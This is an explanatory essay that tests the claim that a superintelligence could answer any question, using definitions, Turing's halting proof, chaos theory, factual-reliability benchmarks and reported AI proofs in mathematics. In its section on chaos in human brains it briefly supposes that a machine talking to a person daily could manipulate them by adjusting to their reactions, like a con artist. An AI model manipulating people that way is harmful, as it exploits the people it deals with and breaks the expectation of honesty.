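# Omniscience as a description of superintelligence: does "it can answer any question" convey what advanced AI could do?

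## The claim that a superintelligence could answer any question

A superintelligence is an AI that would far exceed human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. People who explain the idea to newcomers sometimes describe it as a machine that can answer any question. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay that rejects this description, says its believers imagine a machine that can correctly answer questions such as how a protein folds, which theory of physics is right, what a market will do or what a person will decide next year. This description can be called the omniscience framing.

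The claim that a superintelligence could answer any question often comes with a stronger one, that the machine or its owner could do anything, because people could ask it how. Listeners who accept this may expect unlimited miracles or catastrophes, while those who notice that no machine could know everything may dismiss superintelligence as a fantasy and stop worrying about it. Both reactions depend on what "superintelligence" is supposed to mean.

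### Superintelligence, omniscience and omnipotence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it excels only at chess.

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), has since set a higher and more concrete bar. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It would do so on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Such a group would be about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation. Its technology is limited to that of 2010 because a group with better tools could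 first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem. The paper keeps the older term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of a median human.

Both definitions compare a machine with people, whereas a being is omniscient, on the standard philosophical definition, if it knows every true proposition. A machine could outperform people on a question without answering it. For example, if ten thousand experts worked on a question for ten years and made no progress, a machine that ruled out a few wrong answers in one year would have done better than they did.

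Omnipotence is the ability to bring about anything that is possible. Philosophers usually include "that is possible" so that being unable to draw a square circle does not count as a weakness.

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. (Computer scientists also use the word for a hypothetical device that instantly answers one class of questions, such as whether a given program will ever stop running. They use it to compare the difficulty of problems, without assuming that anyone could build it.) An agent chooses actions, such as running code, sending messages or placing orders, to bring about outcomes. The claim that a superintelligence could answer any question describes an oracle, but most hopes and fears about superintelligence concern things that only an agent, or a person acting on an oracle's advice, could do.

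### From answering any question to doing anything

People rarely write out the argument that connects the two. In full it has four steps, where G stands for any goal whatever, such as the end of malaria or control of a country:

1. A superintelligence can answer any question.
2. "How do I bring about G?" is a question, so a superintelligence can supply a plan for any G.
3. Whoever has a correct plan for G can bring about G.
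4. So a superintelligence, or whoever asks it, can bring about anything.

Much of the appeal of this four-step inference comes from step 2, which easily turns a claim about knowledge into a claim about action because anyone can phrase a practical problem as a question. Someone who accepts the first three steps has to accept the fourth, but each step rests on an assumption.

- To accept step 1, one has to assume that every question has an answer, and that enough intelligence will find it with the evidence and computing power available.
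- To accept step 2, one has to assume that the correct answer to "How do I bring about G?" is always a plan, and never "nothing you can do will bring it about".
- To accept step 3, one has to assume that the holder of the plan has the means to carry it out, and that other people will not get in the way.
- To accept step 4 in both its versions, one has to assume that it makes no difference whether the machine acts or a person acts on its advice.

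A weaker version of the argument replaces "any question" with "a very wide range of questions", and "anything" with "many things that people cannot do now". This version doesn't require omniscience, so a proof that omniscience is impossible would not refute it. Much of the public talk about superintelligence is too loose to show which version the speaker means.

### What company leaders have claimed

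Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has come closest to asserting step 1. According to Benzinga's *Masayoshi Son Sees AI Surpassing Human Intelect And Infiltrating Every Industry*, Son told a symposium at the University of Tokyo that AGI would be like a "crystal ball" that gives accurate answers to any question. The University of Tokyo's (2023) programme for a symposium on 4 July 2023 lists Son and Japan's prime minister as speakers. The evidence for Son's wording is thin, because Benzinga's item is a machine-written summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report and puts only "crystal ball" in quotation marks. Son also may not have meant the comparison literally.

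In October 2023, Son predicted that AGI would arrive within ten years and would have ten times the intelligence of all humanity combined, according to a Reuters report carried by CNN (2023). He used the term "AGI", but others would call a system that intelligent a superintelligence.

Son used the crystal ball image again in February 2025, this time with a prop. On stage in Tokyo with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, he held a shiny blue ball to promote an AI service named Cristal (Euronews, 2025). "This will be super-intelligence for the company", Son said. SoftBank's (2025) own account of the event described office work rather than prediction. AI agents would write financial reports, draft documents and handle customers' inquiries, and SoftBank planned to automate more than 100 million of its workflows. Altman told the audience that such an agent would need a connection to all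 of a company's systems, as well as its knowledge base and code. Even in this sales pitch, what the service could do depended partly on access that a company would have to grant.

Son was still making large claims in June 2026. The Next Web (2026) paraphrased him as telling shareholders that artificial superintelligence would solve problems that humanity had never imagined it could solve. That is less than a promise to solve every problem.

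In an essay of 30 July 2025, which Axios' *Shield your eyes* (2025) excerpted, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg looked forward to everyone having a personal superintelligence that "helps you achieve your goals" and helps people create what they want to see in the world. This is closer to the end of the inference than to its beginning, and resembles step 4 in the version where the power goes to whoever asks. But the verb "helps" makes the promise much weaker than that step, and the promise does not require a machine that knows everything.

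Fortune (2026) reported in January that Altman uses "superintelligence" for AI that would be smarter than all humans combined. This goes further than Bostrom's definition, but it still leaves open how many questions all humans combined could answer.

### Legg's "absolute power"

The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, reports that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said in interviews that superintelligent AI will be "something approaching absolute power". At first, this remark looks like a plain assertion of the conclusion.

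Legg may have said so in an interview, but the phrase goes back to the closing pages of *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg's 2008 doctoral dissertation. Legg there quotes Lord Acton's saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and replies that power is neither good nor evil in itself and only amplifies its holder's intentions. Legg then writes that if there is ever to be something approaching absolute power, a superintelligent machine "would come close". The FAQ left out this condition and presented the remark as a prediction.

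Legg's reason had nothing to do with answering questions. As the book chapter *Safe Superintelligence* recounts, the dissertation defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". If that is what intelligence means, then a superintelligent machine is powerful by definition, which is what Legg went on to point out. The mathematical form of the definition, which Legg developed with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, gives an agent π the score

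Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more.

This formula has no separate term for knowledge, which raises an agent's score only where it helps the agent collect reward. An agent can also score highly without succeeding in every environment. Where nothing an agent does affects the reward, for example, every agent collects the same amount. So when Legg says such a machine could achieve "a vast range of goals", he is making a much weaker claim than that it could achieve any goal.

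The writer Sam Harris argued similarly in 2015, in Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, that a superintelligent machine would "by definition" be capable of waging war with unprecedented power. Arguments of this kind reach a conclusion about power without steps 1 to 3, because their definition of superintelligence already includes it. But the definition doesn't establish that a given machine meets it. Someone would still have to find out whether an oracle that answered questions brilliantly could also achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

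Eighteen years after the dissertation, Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* with Genewein and eleven others. They state that "ASI is neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and argue that far exceeding human intelligence implies neither property because physics and the theory of computation limit any system. They add that an ASI might still be unable to cure ageing or reshape matter at will.

The 2026 paper's denial of omniscience is consistent with Legg's 2008 warning about how much power such a machine might have. Genewein and colleagues take their notion of intelligence from the same score. The theoretical agent with the highest possible score, which they call "Universal AI", still has to learn about its surroundings from experience. No computer could run it exactly, and real systems could only approximate it. They warn readers against concluding that the machine's power has no limits,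 but they also think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, so their denial of omniscience does not come from doubt about how far AI could go.

Others who expect dramatic change have made similar denials. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how many of the challenges created by a burst of AI-driven progress people could leave to an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably does what its makers intend. They answer that people could leave it some but "not all of them", in part because some would arrive before the superintelligence did.

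### What critics say that others believe

The plainest statements of the idea that a superintelligence would be omniscient come from people who reject it. Heninger and Johnson (2023) begin *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* by observing that people often implicitly assume that the power of a superintelligence will be "practically unbounded". They name nobody who holds this view, but they suggest that it attracts people because humans are unlikely to be near the maximum of possible intelligence, AI already beats people at some tasks, and the world may be as predictable as Pierre-Simon Laplace supposed in 1814, when he imagined an intelligence to which nothing would be uncertain. *The Structure of Opacity* attributes the belief to a "common fantasy" and also names nobody who holds it.

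The discussion post *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring "a correspondingly large increase in power". His objection is about proportion, though, and someone could accept that assumption without believing that either intelligence or power is unlimited.

Critics attribute the idea that superintelligence means omniscience to others more often than advocates state it, at least in these published remarks from 2023 to 2026. Son's crystal ball is the one clear case of an advocate describing a machine with an answer to everything, and it is known only secondhand. But this count may be unfair to the critics, because a search for quotations would miss unstated reasoning. Heninger and Johnson describe an *implicit* assumption, and a person can go from "it will be far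 smarter than us" to "it will find a way" without claiming that the machine knows everything.

Critics and advocates also tend to have different machines in mind. Heninger and Johnson define superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory, constrained only by the laws of physics. They have good reason to, since any limit on such a machine also applies to anything less intelligent. But this machine is far more extreme than the one Bostrom defines. Readers who learn about the subject from its critics could easily conclude that everyone else expects to build the extreme version.

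Altman declined to endorse step 1 in March 2024, in a conversation recorded in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. Discussing what to ask the first AGI, he said he would love to know the theory of everything in physics, but did not expect the machine to be able to supply it, or even to answer yes or no on whether such a theory exists or whether there are alien civilisations. He suggested it might reply that people must first build it a piece of equipment and take five measurements. The first AGI is a lower standard than superintelligence, but this explanation would apply to smarter systems too.

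## Which questions have answers that a machine could reach

In Altman's example, people must build some equipment and take five measurements before the machine can reply, because thinking alone cannot settle the question. Other questions need no measurements. The prime factors of a number, for example, follow from the rules of arithmetic, so a machine could find them just by calculating. Step 1 of the four-step inference, the claim that a superintelligence can answer any question, does not distinguish between these two kinds of question.

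### Seven kinds of question

| Kind of question | Example | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded facts | In what year did this court decide this case? | Access to the record or a memory of it, and a way to tell good records from bad ones |
| Unrecorded facts about the present or past | How many fish are in this lake? | New observations, or traces from which to work out the fact |
| Logical and mathematical consequences | What are the prime factors of 1591? | A good method and enough computing time |
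| What would happen if someone did something | Would this drug shrink this tumour? | An accurate model of causes, good measurements of the starting conditions and often an experiment |
| How to do something | How can this city halve its traffic deaths? | All of the above, and a search through the available actions, which may find none that works |
| What is valuable | Is a longer life better than a freer one? | Philosophers disagree |
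| Questions with no determinate answer | How many grains of sand make a heap? | Nothing would help |

Most practical questions mix these kinds. A doctor deciding how to treat a patient needs recorded facts about drugs, an unrecorded fact about the patient's kidneys, and some arithmetic to set the dose.

More thinking helps most with logical and mathematical consequences, and only up to a point with unrecorded facts. Suppose someone tosses a coin in an empty room and pockets it without looking. If the toss left no trace, the evidence available afterwards is the same whether the coin landed heads or tails. A machine that reasons from the evidence will give the same answer in both cases, so if it names a side, it will be wrong in one of them. However intelligent the machine is, the best it could do is give even odds.

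Most events do leave traces, though, and intelligence affects how much anyone can learn from them. Tree rings preserve evidence of droughts that nobody wrote down, but people could read it only after they understood how the rings form. A superintelligence might recover many facts that people now consider lost. It might also need only five well-chosen measurements where a human team would need five hundred, but someone would still have to take those measurements.

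Whether and how a machine could answer questions of value depends on what, if anything, makes an answer true. If moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion and reasoning can reach them, these questions resemble questions in mathematics. If moral truths depend on what people would want after careful reflection, the machine would have to observe people. If there are no moral truths, the machine could describe what people value and point out where their views conflict, but it would have no right answer to find.

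Even the facts and the reasoning together do not settle some questions. For example, nobody can say how many grains make a heap, and a common explanation is that the word "heap" has no exact boundary. If that explanation is right, a machine that answered "forty-one" would only be proposing a definition.

### What philosophers mean by omniscience

The standard definition of omniscience is knowing every true proposition. Some philosophers add that an omniscient being must also know which propositions are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* points out that this requirement adds nothing, because for every false proposition there is a true one that says it is false, and the being already knows every true proposition.

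An omniscient being might still be unable to answer every question, since the definition covers only truths. The philosopher Peter Geach held that there is no future to be known, apart from present trends and tendencies. If he was right, a being could be omniscient without knowing whether a man will mow his lawn tomorrow, because there is no truth about it yet. Taken literally, then, step 1 requires more than omniscience.

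Another difficulty concerns what people know about themselves. In a 1966 paper, Norman Kretzmann imagined Jones, a hospital patient with amnesia, who might read in a newspaper that Jones is in hospital without realising that he is Jones. Kretzmann argued that only Jones can know what Jones expresses by saying "I am in hospital", so no other being could know everything. One reply is that an omniscient being need only know what is true from Jones's point of view, without occupying it. A similar gap could arise for a machine. A program with a complete inventory of the world's computers would still have to find out which one it was running on.

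Patrick Grim raised a more technical objection in 1988, arguing that nobody could know all truths because there is no set of all truths. His argument relies on Georg Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members. A set of three things, for example, has eight subsets, counting the empty set and the full set. The theorem also holds for infinite sets. Grim's argument then runs as follows:

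1. Suppose that there is a set T that contains every truth.
2. Pick any truth, such as "snow is white". Each subset of T either contains this truth or does not, and for each subset there is a further truth stating which.
3. So there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of T.
4. By Cantor's theorem, T has more subsets than members. So there are more truths than T contains, which contradicts the assumption that T contains them all.

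Alvin Plantinga replied that knowing every truth does not require a set of all truths. A parallel argument shows that there is no set of all propositions, yet people can still sensibly say that every proposition is either true or false.

This dispute matters little for superintelligence. The truths that cause the trouble are about which sets contain which truths, and curing malaria doesn't require a complete list of them. A real machine would fall short of omniscience anyway, because its memory is finite. But it could still work out answers it hasn't stored, just as a short program for addition can compute sums that nobody has ever stored.

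### Knowing the rules without knowing what follows from them

Many formal theories of knowledge assume that anyone who knows certain facts also knows everything that follows from them. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience, and no human has it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

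Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people, if asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591, can soon confirm it, for instance by noticing that (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. Far fewer could quickly name the prime factors of 1591, although the answer contains the same information. So it is hard to say whether most people "know" the factors.

Aaronson argues that knowing such things usually means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. The school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. The fastest method known in 2011 for finding the prime factors of an n-digit number took roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps on an ordinary computer, which eventually outgrows any fixed power of n. Someone can therefore have a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring. Aaronson acknowledges that this explanation has a weakness, because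 any single question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 a prime number?" is hard as a question about large numbers in general but trivial as a question about numbers that end in 0.

Some answers can be derived in principle but would take too much computation to derive in practice. A computer could find every proof of up to n symbols by trying all the possibilities, about 2^n of them if each symbol is a 0 or a 1. For n = 1000 that is about 10^301 candidates, and Aaronson notes that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before any computer had checked them.

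In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked whether some method could find proofs much faster than checking every possible proof. The general question, now known as P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the answer were yes, and the method were fast in practice, a machine could find a proof of reasonable length for almost any statement that had one. Nearly all experts expect the answer to be no.

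A superintelligence would presumably have better methods than people and run them for longer, so it would know many more consequences of what people already know. It still would not be logically omniscient, since some consequences have no proof short enough for any computer to write down.

### The halting problem

Some classes of questions defeat every computer, however much time it has, even though each question in the class has a definite answer. The best-known class asks whether a given program will eventually stop, or "halt". Every program either halts or runs forever, but running it may not reveal which, since a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single program can give the right answer in every case. The proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction:

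1. Suppose that a program H always reports correctly whether a given program would halt on a given input.
2. Using H, write another program, D, that takes the text of any program P as its input. D first uses H to find out whether P would halt when given its own text.
3. If H reports that P would halt, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that P would run forever, D halts.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H reports that D will halt, D loops forever. If H reports that D will run forever, D halts.
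5. H is wrong either way, so no program can do what H was supposed to do.

Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will halt, but many individual cases can still be solved. For instance, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem will never halt, which people have known since Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed the theorem's proof in the 1990s.

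Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that a superintelligence almost certainly could not escape the result by being something other than an ordinary computer. As far as anyone knows, every physical system obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although it may take exponentially longer. So new hardware might reach some answers faster, but it could not compute anything that ordinary computers cannot compute in principle. Fox treats this as a well-supported thesis about physics that nobody can prove mathematically.

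Even a device that broke this rule could not answer everything. Suppose a device correctly answered every halting question about ordinary programs. Turing's proof does not rule it out, because the device is not a program and D could not contain it. But people could then write a new kind of program that consults the device as it runs. If one of these programs, H*, could always tell whether programs of the new kind halt, someone could use it to write a program D* that does the opposite of whatever H* predicts about it, and the same contradiction would follow. So H* cannot exist, and the device cannot settle halting questions about the programs that consult it. A stronger device might settle them, but programs that consulted it would raise further questions, and so on without end.

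If "any question" is meant literally, the halting problem refutes step 1. It does not refute the weaker version of the argument, since finding a cure for a disease does not require a method that settles every halting question.

### The proofs of November 2026

AI has recently made major progress in working out mathematical consequences. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but had produced a related new result in the attempt. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and has deep implications for how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November of that year, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

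The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks. The volunteers confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was the right one and that the code ran without errors. They then used two independent tools to confirm that the code proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers to confirm that the reasoning was valid.

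Days later, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. The determinant is easy to compute. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the new proofs show that computing the permanent of an n-by-n grid takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of n. Anthropic's proof shows that it takes at least roughly exp((log n)^(4/3)), while the best known method takes about 2^n, so the exact number is still unknown.

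OpenAI then settled how fast anyone can multiply two large n-by-n matrices, a question mathematicians had studied since the late 1960s. The school method takes about n³ steps. In October OpenAI had proved that about n^(9/4) steps are enough, and on 24 November it proved that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent would be 2.

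These results show how far real thinkers have been from logical omniscience. The Riemann hypothesis followed all along from axioms that mathematicians have used for about a century, so a logically omniscient being who knew those axioms would have known it too. The results also show that a machine can make great progress on questions that have defeated experts for generations. But VP ≠ VNP and the matrix multiplication result prove that certain tasks require a minimum number of steps, and those minimums apply to a superintelligence too.

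Limits that experts have assumed but not proved are less secure. Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve. The refutation lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the VP ≠ VNP result brought it back to 96%. When he wrote on 25 November, nobody had settled P versus NP, but he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. People who argue that some task will always be too hard for AI should therefore check whether anyone has proved that limit.

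A machine can also give an answer without an explanation. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he released only the code. The checks show that the hypothesis is true, but not why. OpenAI had released more than 370 other results in October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

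The two releases also differed in how much human help the machine had. Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts. The October results are closer to the popular idea of a machine that answers when someone simply asks.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. The machine needs no new observations, it can try again as often as its computing resources allow, and a program such as Lean can check whether a finished formal proof is correct. A biologist who wants to know what a drug does in the body has none of these advantages. Aaronson hoped, but did not predict, that the upheaval would stay within "our little corner of the world that involves hard math problems". Better mathematics would help with many questions in science and engineering, but the November proofs are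 direct evidence about only one of the seven kinds of question.

### Reliability on recorded facts

Questions about recorded facts seem like they should be much easier, since someone already knows the answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models remember such facts. Each model received 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The questions had short, exact answers, such as the energy content of a ton of coal coke to one decimal place. The models could not search the web or use other tools, and they were told that declining to answer was better than answering wrongly.

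Most tests of this sort count only correct answers, which rewards guessing. Jackson and colleagues used this score instead:

score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partly correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of questions that the model declined. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong therefore scores 20, while a more cautious model that gets 40 right and declines the rest scores 40. A model that declined every question would score 0.

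In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, so a score of zero would have been enough for fourth place. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were correct slightly more often, 39% of the time against 36% for Claude, but they scored lower because they were much more likely to give a wrong answer when they lacked the right one.

Models have improved a lot since then. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the live results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with a score of 67 and 79% of its answers correct. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and declined or got partly right the other 9% or so. It therefore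 gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

Other models are much better at avoiding wrong answers when they can't give a correct one. When two versions of Google's Gemini 4 failed to answer correctly, only 4% of their responses were wrong, and the rest were partly correct or declined to answer. The small model LFM3-1.7B came third on this measure with 8%, ahead of many models that answer far more questions correctly. Someone consulting an oracle would want it to know a lot and to say reliably when it doesn't know, and no model leads on both.

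The test's makers chose questions that leading models find difficult, so the 12% is not Fable 5.2's error rate on everyday questions. A model with access to the records could also look up many of the answers, but only if it recognises that it needs to.

### Why success on hard questions does not guarantee success on easy ones

A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis would probably also be good at ordinary algebra. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that it is a mistake to assume the same of machines, as people tend to do. Their definition of intelligence resembles Legg's, but they stress that there are very many possible goals and environments, and that a mind can be good at some without being good at others. In their view, any single scale that ranks minds by intelligence depends on arbitrary choices about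 which abilities count and how much.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses do not follow the human pattern. Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can make a program mislabel a picture by altering it in ways too subtle for people to see, even though the program correctly identifies objects in a vast range of ordinary pictures. One explanation is that the program responds consistently to features that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes with optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack intelligence.

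Their argument applies to both enthusiasts and sceptics. Excellent results on one kind of task, such as proving a famous conjecture, do not show that an AI has broad ability, and a ridiculous mistake, such as a wrong figure for coal coke, does not show that it lacks broad ability.

Consistent with this, Jackson and colleagues found in their 2025 benchmark that general ability did not consistently predict factual reliability. Some models that did well on a broad set of other tests did badly on recorded facts, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older and generally weaker model, did comparatively well. Those models are now out of date, and later ones may perform more evenly across both kinds of test.

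Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and predict that humans will probably keep some advantages for as long as human minds and AI systems work differently. This is harder to establish, because even if different designs lead to different weaknesses, a machine's weakest ability could still be better than the human equivalent. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would outperform humans in virtually all domains, but it could still be much better at some kinds of question than at others, so people who consulted it would need to know its record on the kind of question they were asking.

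## How far ahead any system can predict

Many of the questions people would most like to ask a superintelligence are about the future. In 1814, the French mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that could answer all of them. It would know every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could calculate everything that followed. In a passage that Heninger and Johnson quote, Laplace concluded that "the future, as the past, would be present in its eyes".

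Laplace didn't expect anyone to reach this standard. He thought that even astronomy, which can predict eclipses centuries ahead, gave only a feeble idea of it. Heninger and Johnson argue that nearly perfect knowledge of the present would not give a superintelligence nearly perfect knowledge of the future in many systems, because those systems are chaotic even if the laws of nature leave nothing to chance.

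### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they change the outcome completely. Such a system can follow exact rules with no randomness at all. Suppose that someone measures its starting state with a small error, δ. After a time t, the error will typically have grown to about

δ · e^(λt)

where e is about 2.718 and λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some larger size, Δ, which depends on what the forecaster needs to know. Setting the grown error equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon, T:

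T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which increases very slowly as the number inside it grows, so even much better measurements extend the horizon only a little. A thousandfold improvement in precision halves the initial error about ten times, since 2^10 is 1,024, so it extends the horizon by about ten error-doubling periods. If errors double every day, that is ten days. Another ten days would take another thousandfold improvement, and an extra year would take measurements about 10^110 times as precise.

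A superintelligence could make δ smaller by designing better instruments, or make Δ larger by answering a vaguer question. But λ depends on the system, not on who is studying it. Heninger and Johnson add that some error would always remain, because computers round off numbers, outside forces disturb the system, and heat and quantum effects jostle its atoms.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, separated by gaps L of 5 cm. A ball that arrives slightly off its expected line strikes the curved edge at a slightly different angle and leaves in a different direction. By the time it reaches the next disk, its error has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5.

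After 12 bounces, the error has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, so an initial error the size of an atom, about 10^(−10) metres, has become 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could tell whether the ball would hit the next disk or miss it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, however good its simulation and equipment.

The figure of 12 bounces is approximate. Heninger argues that quantum mechanics rules out placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, because a more precise position would mean a less precise velocity. For an object as heavy as a pinball, quantum mechanics allows a much smaller error, but even an initial error a million times smaller would add only eight or nine bounces to the forecast.

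Heninger also concludes that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Yet he observes that professional pinball players do very well. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. This keeps the ball away from the chaotic part of the table.

In an online discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one participant quotes the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until they are too tired. Another objects that these players refute the conclusion about skill. The calculation limits how far ahead anyone can predict an undisturbed ball, but it doesn't include a player or show how many points one could score.

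### How planners cope with chaos

A planner often needs only the statistics of a chaotic system, which can be predictable even when single events are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A bridge engineer needs to know how strong the wind can get, not on which day. Heninger and Johnson agree and think a superintelligence could predict such statistics better than people can. They add that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system started, so even averages become unreliable.

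A planner can also avoid plans that depend on unpredictable things. A traveller who can't tell whether fog will close the airport next month can book a train.

When the unpredictable part is unavoidable, a planner can keep correcting course. Suppose a device could locate the pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. By the next bounce the error would have grown to about half a millimetre, and the device could measure and nudge again. This could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely, even though the measurements would be a million times coarser than the width of an atom. Without the nudges, the same measurements could predict only about three bounces. The commenter on the pinball essay gives a real example, the hot gas inside an experimental fusion reactor. The gas is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast control systems that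 aren't very intelligent hold it in place.

A tiny push to a chaotic system at the right moment can have a huge effect later. Some people argue that this makes the system easier to control, and engineers do use this sensitivity in a field called the control of chaos. But choosing the right push requires knowing the system's state and rules precisely enough to tell where each push would lead. A single push today would change next year's weather, but nobody could know whether it would prevent a hurricane or cause one. Someone who keeps observing and correcting the system needs less precise knowledge, but loses control soon after the corrections stop.

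The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes a more general objection. If chaos prevented effective planning, it would prevent human planning too, and people regularly plan successfully. A defender of the chaos argument could answer that people have already found most of the world's regularities, leaving mostly chaos for a superintelligence to find. The essay replies that this would be very hard to show, partly because the claim would have to be consistent with the further progress that people themselves expect to make. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would find many new regularities in any particular field.

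So chaos refutes step 1 of the four-step inference for questions about exactly what a chaotic system will do beyond its prediction horizon. It puts a much weaker limit on what a planner could achieve. That limit matters most when someone must act once, cannot correct the action later, and depends on a chaotic detail. For example, a superintelligence could not promise sunshine to a couple choosing a date today for an outdoor wedding next June, but it would probably advise them to book a tent in case of rain.

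### Chaos in human brains

Heninger and Johnson doubt that a superintelligent machine could know what a person will decide next year, though people who picture an all-knowing machine sometimes expect this. They report that single neurons, small networks of neurons, and neurons in the sense organs of living animals can all behave chaotically in some circumstances and non-chaotically in others.

They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. They think it only plausible that some human abilities depend on the amplification of atomic-scale uncertainty. They do not claim to know whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether atomic-scale errors ever grow large enough to change what someone does.

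If chaos in the brain makes people's responses hard to predict, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate them. But this would give people only limited protection, because manipulation doesn't require complete prediction. A con artist watches how a victim reacts and adjusts the story. A machine that talked to someone every day could do the same, even if it couldn't predict what that person would do over the next year.

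### The weather

Weather forecasting is a good test of how much AI can gain in a chaotic system, because forecasters have measured their errors for decades. Meteorologists have long thought that nobody could usefully forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. More recent simulations put the limit at about 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

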